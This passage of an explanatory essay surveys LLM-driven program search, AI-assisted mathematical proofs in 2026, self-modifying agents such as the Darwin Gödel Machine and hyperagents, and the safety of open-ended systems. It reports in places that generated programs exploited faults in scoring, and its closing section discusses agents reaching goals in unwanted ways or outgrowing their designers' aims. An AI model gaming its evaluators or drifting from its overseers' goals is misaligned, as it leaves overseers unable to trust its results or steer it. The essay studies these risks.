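In a follow-up study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several (*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, 2026). One improvement was a new bound for the finite field Kakeya problem, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains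 a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve also found an optimal arrangement of tiles for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Georgiev and colleagues also noted that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem from the person setting the problem could determine whether the search improved a bound or got stuck.

### Twenty dollars and no selection

None of this shows whether the search needs an archive and a scheme for choosing parents. Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling repeatedly asks a language model for a program from scratch and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, shows the model three chosen at random from those that ran without errors, along with their scores, and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again. Neither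 method selects programs by score until it picks the best one at the end.

The researchers took nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and gave every method the same 20-dollar budget, the same prompts and models from Google's Gemini 2.5 family. Their table lists the best results, with AlphaEvolve's published figures for reference.

| Problem | Better if | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
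|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
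| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling on four. Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four, though AlphaEvolve had an unknown and probably larger budget and more expert guidance. On the kissing number problem, sequential sampling, independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve all fell far short even of the old record of 592.

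Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge that they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, because running all three methods costs more than 70 dollars a problem. One lucky or unlucky run could therefore change the count of six. The broader finding, that simple methods perform similarly to a much more elaborate one, doesn't depend on any single problem.

Simple methods also often beat more elaborate searches outside mathematics. On ten optimisation problems taken from programming contests, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, while independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. In another test, the systems designed sequences of language-model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Every automated search did worse than simply asking the model the same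 question several times and taking the most common answer. The searches had scored each design on only 90 answers, so they often picked designs that had scored well by luck.

### Hints and restated problems

Gideoni and colleagues found larger effects when they changed what a person had written. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes the best known total and advice such as placing larger circles in the centre. The system found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a plain description of the problem. Three runs is a small sample, but the result suggests that a system can look efficient because somebody gave it good advice.

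The same advice made the simple methods slightly worse. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the advice to correct that system's typical mistakes, which other methods may not make.

Restating a problem had a clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each has a smallest distance from zero beyond which it stays non-negative. The product of these two distances can't fall below a certain constant, and any suitable function gives an upper limit for that constant. Mathematicians had lowered the limit to 0.3523 with functions built from four basic curves. AlphaEvolve searched the same family of functions and reached 0.3521, as did all three methods in the comparison.

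Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight curves and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482. Restating the problem lowered the limit by 0.0039, about twenty times the 0.0002 that searching had already achieved. Narrowing a problem had the opposite effect. When circles were limited to a radius of at most 0.1, all three methods ended at 2.514.

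On these problems, the person who sets the problem determines how good an answer can get, and most reasonable searches come close to that limit. Gideoni and colleagues conclude that current systems show only "a confined form of open-endedness", because these systems don't change how the problem is formulated. This is a fair objection to calling them open-ended, but a language model could also try new formulations. It would need some way to check that it was still answering the original question, because otherwise it could make the problem easier by changing it.

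### Is the archive worth its cost?

Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, replied that a simple search should at least remember its best program. In each round, a frozen model makes up to 512 separate edits to the current best program, and the best edited version replaces that program if it scores at least as well. After 14 rounds, or 7,168 programs, an open model with 20 billion parameters reached a circle-packing total of 2.635983, slightly above any published result. The method also narrowly beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's minimum overlap problem but did not beat it on sums and differences of sets. Beck and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the programs varied and found them all unnecessary.

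Lehman and Stanley warned about this kind of search. It may work here because a language model can replace a program's entire approach in one step, whereas the controllers of their maze robots changed only a little at a time. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a similar search, with one model call per step and no archive beyond the current best program. It reports ten records on Packomania, a website that lists the best known packings, at a total cost of 28 dollars.

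The size of the advantage also depends on how researchers measure the compute each method uses. Many studies let each method generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt includes earlier programs and grows during the run, while a prompt for an independent sample contains only the task. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks and found that an evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an independent sample.

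After the researchers matched the number of tokens and removed programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution beat independent sampling by 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. On the other three, all involving the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23 to 28 percent. That problem asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Improving a good program kept producing gains on this problem. This fits the earlier table, where independent sampling did worst on this problem and sequential sampling matched AlphaEvolve. Evolution's scores were still rising when the comparison ended, so its advantage may be larger over longer runs.

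Rankings also depend on the number of runs. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same systems, found that the system ranked last on a network-planning task with one run ranked first with forty. This weakens the evidence from studies that favour evolutionary systems and from Gideoni and colleagues' count, because both often rely on a single run.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 121 search runs of 100 steps each. About 30 percent of the lines of code added were exact copies of lines the system had deleted earlier. The most common kind of edit adjusted a number, but changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score. On the mathematical tasks, the winning program was typically only six edits away from the starting one. In Picbreeder, by contrast, the skull appeared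 after 74 generations.

Other researchers have found that a good archive helps. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) starts its search from several programs with different structures, including weak ones, and sorts them into a grid like that of MAP-Elites. A small model makes about 90 percent of the edits. Occasionally, a larger model reads the best programs from distant parts of the grid and must write one unlike any of them. LEVI got the best score on six of seven computer-systems tasks for $4.50 to $12.50 each, while rival frameworks had spent $15 to $30.

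Those rivals were other evolutionary frameworks, so the comparison shows that a varied archive can replace an expensive model, but not that it beats repeated sampling. On transaction scheduling, LEVI passed every rival's final score within about 50 evaluations. But Oved and colleagues found that the standard evaluator for this task accepts incomplete schedules, including one that placed 3 of 300 transactions and scored five times the baseline. LEVI's score of 4,464 may well be genuine, since complete schedules in their tests reached 4,386, but confirming it would require inspecting the winning program.

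Two more systems provide evidence that archives help. CodeEvolve keeps a quality-diversity archive and reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems, according to *The Little Scientist* (2026). That is close to the four of nine that sequential sampling managed for 20 dollars, though the problems and budgets may differ. *SeaEvo* (2026) reports gains from keeping a population of written strategies alongside the programs. The evidence for archives is strongest on long, gradual problems such as Heilbronn's, but the evidence that they help in general is weak. That is a much smaller role than they had in open-endedness research on robot walking and Atari games.

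### The mathematics of 2026

While researchers were comparing search methods, general-purpose models started to solve well-known open problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart on a plane. Erdős thought the number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI had been testing the model on a collection of his problems. The proof used ideas from algebraic number theory, a distant field. Mathematicians including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers then checked and simplified it, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026).

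OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer, with results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions took roughly 2,000 dollars' worth of tokens. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model afterwards wrote formal versions. Willison (2026) reads the figure as the cost per problem and notes that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The ten solutions could have come from twelve attempts or from a thousand, which would be very different results.

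In October OpenAI released 706 significant results at once, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The Next Web counts 722 manuscripts, many with formal proofs, and reports OpenAI's warning that the others could contain errors. The results included the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* describes as an important step towards the full Riemann hypothesis.

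The full hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that certain zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. It describes how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Claude, the company's model. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

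### Checking a proof that nobody has read

The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, confirmed the proof. They compiled all 175,187 files and established that the proof relied on no extra assumptions and that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis. Several independent checking programs agreed, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Checking the statement matters because Lean can confirm that a proof is valid but not that someone has entered the right theorem.

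People's understanding of the proof is less advanced. Alpöge admits he doesn't yet understand all the arguments. *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026) reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad criticised him for publishing a proof he didn't fully understand. It also reports that Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released his own long draft proof, produced without AI, on the same day as Alpöge's. By late November Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the formal proof to 76,000 lines, according to thezvi.

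The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis but hasn't decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

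Alpöge has described the method only in outline. He worked with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards certain approaches, while Claude proposed and developed the arguments. His timeline includes determinants and theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that one idea he credits to Claude was how long to make a chain of such lifts. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

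### Who deserves the credit

Code evolution lets researchers replace one part of the system and keep the others. Nobody has done this for the Riemann proof, but an earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. Before Alpöge's project, Anthropic asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a different result about the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined that result. In the November project, an expert directed Claude for six weeks, and the model may also have changed. The success could reflect a better model, better guidance, more effort or all three.

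Other evidence suggests that people still matter a great deal. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that, in a public list of AI work on Erdős's problems, formalising proofs, searching the literature and joint work between people and AI were all more common than results from AI alone. AI had helped to formalise a proof or other result on 184 problems and to search the literature on 77. But the data end on 30 June 2026, before most of the year's striking results.

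The model also matters more than the code-evolution studies suggest, because most of them gave every search the same model or family of models. Beck and colleagues improved their result on Erdős's minimum overlap problem just by switching to a different open model. The unit-distance proof needed knowledge from two distant fields, which a small model might not have had. A complicated search seems less necessary for finding proofs too. DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, which searches for formal proofs, has solved several open Erdős problems, according to *Quo Vadis?* (2026). Gideoni and colleagues report that the developers of AlphaProof Nexus found a very simple version of code evolution competitive with AlphaEvolve at this task, even with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

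### What each camp can claim

Open-endedness researchers can point out that in 2024 Hughes and colleagues recommended this combination of a foundation model that proposes ideas and an outside process that tests them. Human writing gave the models knowledge that no proof checker could have supplied, including the methods of algebraic number theory. And a search with one fixed goal might have discarded Claude's unplanned result about the zeta function.

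But the tradition's more distinctive ideas played a small part. The published accounts credit neither a novelty score nor an archive of stepping stones, and the most famous questions came from people, including the one Riemann posed in 1859. A system can answer such questions very well without being open-ended in the sense of finding its own.

The experience-first camp can point to Lean's proof checks, which are grounded in Silver and Sutton's sense and which AlphaProof also learned from. The 2026 results therefore fit the milder version of the camp's case, but they don't support Ineffable's stricter plan, because all of these models started with human data.

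A model's answers can be checked, however, without the model learning from the results. FunSearch and Beck and colleagues' method both kept the model frozen and used an evaluator to select among its answers. Many recent language models also go through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which would change the model itself based on the results. Press accounts of the Riemann proof describe how Alpöge worked with Claude but not how Anthropic trained it, so they don't show how much of the success came from that kind of training.

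This gap also makes the 2024 prediction hard to assess. Hughes and colleagues expected that scaling models on passive data, which a model receives without influencing it, would soon bring little further progress. Progress in mathematics didn't slow down. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, had given a 10 percent chance that another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems would be solved by the end of 2026. But developers had added reinforcement learning, tools and long chains of reasoning, so this progress doesn't show what passive data alone would have achieved. Thezvi reports that OpenAI has also published how its models' text prediction in pretraining has improved over time. This suggests that pretraining is still improving, though the gains could come from better methods as much as from more data.

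The unit-distance and Riemann proofs refute Silver and Sutton's claim about a ceiling if it means that a system built on human data can't go beyond what people know. They leave open the narrower claim that imitation alone can't, because these systems had more than imitation to rely on. They also leave open the claim about human raters, since a Lean proof doesn't need a human rater.

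## Whether the finds improve the system that made them

FunSearch stored the program that produced its record cap set in a database, but its language model did not change. The system would have started the next problem with the same weights. Most open-ended systems built on foundation models also keep the model frozen and store what they learn in an archive, a library of skills or the code around the model.

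Sutton and Javed object to frozen weights, though Silver and Sutton's definition of reinforcement learning doesn't require the weights to change. Stored code has the advantage that people can read it and often move it to a newer model. But the model's knowledge and habits are the same in every call, so better code can only make better use of abilities the model already has.

Getting better at a task is different from getting better at improving. An agent that goes from solving 30 of 100 programming exercises to solving 50 has got better at the task, but it has got better at improving only if its next round of changes achieves more than the last for the same effort. Predictions that AI progress will feed on itself depend on this second kind of improvement. A rising score is weak evidence for it, because an unchanging procedure can also raise a score for a long time.

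### Voyager's library of skills

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, uses a frozen GPT-4. The model proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as making a stone pickaxe, and writes a short program to carry it out. The game returns errors and results, the model revises the program, and another call to the model checks whether the task succeeded. If it did, the system stores the program in a library with a description. When a similar task comes up, the system retrieves the program and adds it to the prompt, so a new program for fighting zombies can call an older one for making a sword.

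Voyager's developers also put the agent into a new world with an empty inventory and gave it unfamiliar tasks. It completed them with the help of its skill library, while rival agents struggled. In a limited sense, Voyager gets better at improving, because a new skill takes less work when the library already holds its parts. But the procedure for writing, checking and retrieving programs stays as its designers made it, and Minecraft skills don't help with unrelated tasks such as editing a spreadsheet.

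### Agents that edit their own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) applies this idea to the agent itself. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program around the model that holds its prompts, its tools and its rules for what to do when something fails. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program from 2003 that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and measures the result:

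1. It starts an archive with one coding agent.
2. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working descendants so far.
3. A procedure that people wrote examines the parent's code and past results, and produces an instruction about what to improve.
4. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
5. The system tests the copy on coding tasks and adds it to the archive.

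*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the system's results on Polyglot, a benchmark in which an agent has to change existing code to match a description. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark, most of which the agents had not seen during the search. The share reached 38 percent on the 50 tasks that guided the search, so some of the gain was specific to those tasks.

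Coding is a favourable case, because an agent that writes better code should also be better at editing its own code. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for most other skills. An agent that got better at writing poetry would probably be no better at rewriting its scaffold. The procedure in step 3 also limits self-improvement, since people designed it for coding and the agent can't change it.

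### Making the improver editable

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on OMNI, also led the work on both of these systems. A hyperagent is a single program that combines a task agent, which does the work, with a meta agent, which edits the code. The meta agent can therefore rewrite itself. Zhang and colleagues deliberately started with a crude version, in which the task agent made a single call to a frozen model and the meta agent received only the location of the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left.

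On Polyglot, the hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about as large a gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The researchers then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper, and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward and were then tested on writing one that made the robot lift its body as high as possible. The table shows the median test scores over five runs.

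| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents that can't change the meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

In the version without an archive, each new agent replaced the one before it. Both reduced versions did significantly worse than the full system, so self-modification and the archive each seem to matter. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, but the full system had the advantage that nobody had to adapt it by hand.

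The paper-review scores exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were not in the format the grader expected. Judging by one agent's notes on its practice set, the conferences had accepted about half of those papers, so an agent that always answered "accept" in the right format would have scored about 0.5. A median of zero therefore means that most runs ended with an agent that still couldn't give a usable answer. Much of the climb from 0 to 0.710 came from learning the format, and only the part above 0.5 came from learning to judge papers. The robot results are easier to interpret. The full system usually wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version often produced a robot that only stood tall.

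The hyperagents also changed how they worked by writing code to track scores across generations and building a memory to store conclusions. In one note, they recorded that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two.

### Measuring the improver

To find out whether the meta agent itself had improved, Zhang and colleagues tested it on grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, a task that had played no part in its development. They froze the meta agent and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds. Its score was the best new agent's gain over the starting one. For example, a meta agent that raises a task agent from 0.10 to 0.40 scores 0.30.

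| Task agent | Meta agent | Median gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.0 |
| Evolved | Original | 0.100 |
| Original | Evolved | 0.620 |
| Evolved | Evolved | 0.630 |

The evolved agents came from the runs on paper review and robot rewards, so nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. A similar test with agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain. This is good evidence that the hyperagents got better at making improvements, and that the ability carried over to a new subject. But here too, the original agent scored zero because of a formatting failure, so part of what carried over may be as basic as checking an answer's format.

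The advantage also faded in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which the meta agent could keep changing, the system scored 0.640 when it started with evolved agents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains are harder to make at high scores. If so, the experiment can't show whether improvements compound. The researchers acknowledge that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". In the main experiments, people still chose the tasks, the scoring and the rule for picking parents.

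When the researchers replaced the crude task agent with an expert-written grader, the system raised its accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601, a useful gain but a modest one for 200 rounds of work.

### Better evidence and cheaper search

Later systems improve other parts of the loop. The Darwin Gödel Machine usually bases an edit on one failed attempt at one task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editing agent more evidence by also letting it compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or the attempts of two agents from different lineages at the same task.

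Suppose a task depends on five parts of the scaffold, such as finding the right file and running the tests, and one part is faulty. After a single failure, any of the five could be at fault, so a random guess is right one time in five. If the agent also fails a task that shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must be in one of those two and a guess is right half the time. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this in a simplified model, which assumes that the comparison is sound. Two failures with unrelated causes would lead the editor to the wrong part.

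Changing only the scaffold raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8 to 93.3 percent on Polyglot. The same scaffold reached 96.9 percent with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although that figure includes whatever that model could already do. A model with fixed weights can therefore have a lot of ability that a poor scaffold fails to use. The benchmark has little room left to measure further gains, since a score of 93.3 percent leaves only 15 of its 225 exercises unsolved. Liu and colleagues thought of the comparisons, so the advance in how the system improves itself came from people.

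In *Dream-RSI* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, let the system rewrite its own search policy, the code that decides which line of attempts to continue, how many to run at once and when to stop. Testing a search policy is normally slow because it takes a whole search, so they test new policies on the records of old searches.

Suppose an earlier search spent 40 attempts on an approach that never scored above 0.6, then reached 0.9 after ten attempts at another. A policy that drops an approach after five attempts without progress would have needed only 15. A program can work this out from the stored scores without calling the language model for new attempts. An agent writes several policies, the system replays each on all the stored searches, and the best one runs the next real search. However, a replay covers only what earlier searches tried, so it can't count discoveries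 a policy might have made elsewhere.

The main experiment compared this system with one that had the same model and starting policy but never changed the policy. Both wrote GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. On two of four tasks, the adapting system's kernels reached about the same speed with 1.79 and 2.43 times fewer attempts. On the other two, it found kernels that were 1.44 and 2.09 times faster in a similar number of attempts. Because only the search policy differed, this is direct evidence that the system got better at making improvements, at least within one family of tasks. In a separate test on a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system improved an agent's scaffold by more than eight points. Zheng and colleagues did not run the fixed-policy comparison there because they estimated it would cost over $100,000.

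### Training the model on its own searches

A scaffold can't give a model knowledge or habits it lacks, which is the strongest reason for changing the weights as well. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that do this during a search, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover. They work like ordinary code evolution, except that after each batch of programs, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to favour the kinds that scored well, and the updated model writes the next batch. The model therefore learns from measured results, as Silver and Sutton recommend.

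When the task is over, however, these systems throw the new weights away. Lee and colleagues wanted a model to keep what it learns about searching, so they trained one on records of many searches:

1. They collected 371 optimisation tasks, including contest programming, GPU kernels, mathematical constructions and fitting formulas to data.
2. They had a very large model, with 397 billion parameters, run an evolutionary search on each task, and recorded every change it made to a program along with the resulting score.
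3. They removed faulty records, which left about 157,000. Some 39 percent of the changes improved the program and 41 percent made it worse.
4. They trained small models, of 2 to 9 billion parameters, to reproduce the changes that had led to improvements.

They set aside 16 of the tasks and added six new contest problems, for 22 test tasks. They also trained a small model during the search, using an open-source reproduction of TTT-Discover. The table compares the approaches for Qwen3-8B on two problems from the code-evolution studies.

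| Training | Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | Packing 26 circles (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None, weights frozen | 0.403585 | 1.797576 |
| On records of other searches, then frozen | 0.381236 | 1.822617 |
| During the search | 0.380956 | 2.635983 |
| On records of other searches, then during the search | 0.380948 | 2.635983 |

On the circle-packing problem, the model that kept training during the search matched the best known total, while the frozen model did worse than a plain grid of 25 equal circles, whose radii total 2.5. But the budgets were unequal. The frozen models had 100 steps, while the original TTT-Discover costs about $500 per task.

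Larger frozen models have done about as well, as in Beck and colleagues' simple search and Gideoni and colleagues' 20-dollar runs. So updating the weights can make up for a small model, but on these problems it is an expensive substitute for a bigger one. The best argument for it at the frontier is TTT-Discover's result with a 120-billion-parameter model, which reached 0.380876 on the Erdős problem, narrowly beating the best human figure of 0.380927. ThetaEvolve did worse than the frozen system AlphaEvolve on an autocorrelation inequality where lower is better. Zheng and colleagues list their results as 1.493 and 1.4557, though AlphaEvolve used much stronger models.

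Training on records of other searches transferred less well than one would expect from the headline figure. Lee and colleagues report an average gain of about 10 percent for their largest model, which has 9 billion parameters, and between 1.6 and 3.4 percent for the smaller ones. On five of the ten tasks, the largest model gained less than 2 percent or got slightly worse. Its biggest gain, 65 percent, was on circle packing, where its result rose from 1.17 to 1.94 but still fell short of the plain grid.

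The 4-billion-parameter model's average would be negative without its 74 percent jump in transaction scheduling. As with LEVI's score on the same task, someone would have to inspect the winning program before relying on that jump.

Other results are more encouraging. On the six contest problems, the largest model's average score rose from 32 to 46 out of 100. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 improved results on unseen tasks by 14 percent on average, which suggests the models learned something general about search. On one contest problem, the untrained model kept repeating a single approach, while the trained one borrowed methods from recommender systems and numerical optimisation.

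Failures were useful too, but only as negative examples. When Lee and colleagues trained a model to imitate every recorded change, good and bad, its Erdős score was 0.492, barely better than the starting program's 0.495 (lower is better). When they used the bad changes to teach the model what to avoid, results improved in seven of eight comparisons.

The result in the last row of the table resembles that of the hyperagents' long run. Practice on other problems gave the model a head start, but once it could also learn during the search, the advantage shrank to 0.000008 on one problem and disappeared on the other. For circle packing, this may only mean there is no better packing left to find, since several systems have reached the same total.

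Lee and colleagues' method partly combines the two camps' approaches. An evaluator measured which changes worked, but the changes came from a larger model, so the small models learned by imitation. They also had only one round of training. To come closer to what Sutton and Javed want, the trained model would have to run the next searches itself, learn from them, and keep doing this without forgetting what it learned earlier.

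### Recursive's three records

Recursive, Clune and Rocktäschel's company, published its first results in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* on 11 June 2026. The company's system proposes an idea, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. It follows many lines of research at once and combines promising ones. Recursive says this applies the principles of open-ended algorithms.

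| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Write fast GPU kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware | 0.699 | 0.754 |

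Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The previous best on NanoChat was a strong baseline, produced by several dozen people working with hundreds of AI agents. To make the comparison fairer, Recursive removed minor exploits of the scoring from that solution, averaged its score over ten random starts and ran both solutions on the same type of chip.

In another test, the system started from a deliberately basic training program and improved its score from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the community's best. Recursive acknowledges that the underlying models may already have learned many public techniques, including the community's own, so the result doesn't prove that the system rediscovered them.

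These improvements are real but small. The NanoChat and speedrun records each fell by about 3 percent, and the kernel result closed 18 percent of the remaining gap to the estimated limit. The figures are Recursive's own, and although it released the resulting code for others to check, no outside group appears to have published a check. Amazon repeated the results in its July announcement, but it sells computing to Recursive. In the same announcement, Socher predicted that the company's advantage "will compound" as its research loops run on their own. The benchmarks can't support that prediction, because they measure the training programs and kernels the system produced, not whether it became better at research as it went along.

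Other evidence on automated AI research has the same gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. This figure measures how much of the work Claude does, not whether each model makes the next advance larger. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the newspaper that attempts to have AI train better AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a critic of the race towards such systems, thinks the companies are now much closer to those leaps.

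Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger public test on a related speedrun, with 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Runs lasted up to eight days on eight high-end chips, or 1,536 chip-hours. The company says the field still lacks convincing evaluations of autonomous research. It also doubts that winning speedrun methods would necessarily be useful for training real models.

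### A run that would show continuing improvement

For improvement to sustain itself, each gain has to produce another at least as large. If a system gets 10 percent better and each gain leads to another a fifth as large, the gains are 10, 2, 0.4 and so on, and they never add up to more than 12.5 percent. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimates that the feedback in AI development as a whole would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In this simple picture, that would mean each gain now produces another a tenth to a fifth as large. He says that he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

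Researchers could measure this fraction by extending Zhang and colleagues' test of the meta agent. They would save a copy of the improver every hundred rounds, then give each copy the same untrained agent, frozen model and budget on unfamiliar tasks. If successive copies raised the agent's score by 10, 14, 19 and 25 points, the system would be getting better at improving agents, and at a growing rate. Gains of 10, 14, 15 and 15 would show a plateau. The hyperagent experiment compared only the initial agent with one from later in the run, so its results can't show which pattern occurred.

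The tasks would have to leave plenty of room for improvement, unlike circle packing or Polyglot, and keep changing, or the system could run out of things to learn. Zhang and colleagues suggest generating new tasks to match the agent's abilities, much as POET did with its obstacle courses. For systems that train their weights, researchers would keep the weights from one task to the next, check whether the tenth task took fewer attempts than the first, and then repeat the first to see whether the model had forgotten it.

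A fair comparison would also count what the system spent on improving itself. If it spends $1,000 on a better search policy that saves $50 on every later task, it breaks even after 20 tasks. The control should therefore be the original improver with the whole budget for the tasks. At the price Zheng and colleagues estimated for their control, repeating it five times to rule out luck would cost at least half a million dollars.

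## What each route means for safety

A system that keeps improving also keeps changing, so a safety test applies only to the version tested. Both routes have this problem. People value an open-ended system because it surprises them, but that also makes it hard to predict and steer. An agent that learns from measured rewards has a clearer goal, but it may reach that goal in a way nobody wanted.

### Creativity and control

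*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes two imaginary societies that both want to invent a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and who sees the results. The second society will probably progress slowly. The first will make many more discoveries, but these may include a better biological weapon that everyone will know how to make.

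Part of the difficulty is that the designer of an open-ended search influences the results only indirectly. A designer can train an accurate image classifier by rewarding accuracy, but has to guess which pressures in an open-ended search might produce general intelligence. The agents that emerge may also have goals that differ from what the search selected for. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and gave people a taste for rich food and a desire for sex because these served those ends in the past. Today people use contraception, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

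Ecoffet and colleagues see some good in this gap. Much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because we don't devote ourselves to having as many children as possible. Most safety research tries to make an AI's goals match its designer's, whereas a researcher working on open-ended AI might want agents to outgrow the pressures that produced them. But we approve of how humans outgrew evolution's pressures partly because we are the result. An AI that outgrew its incentives could end up with aims that suit it but not us.

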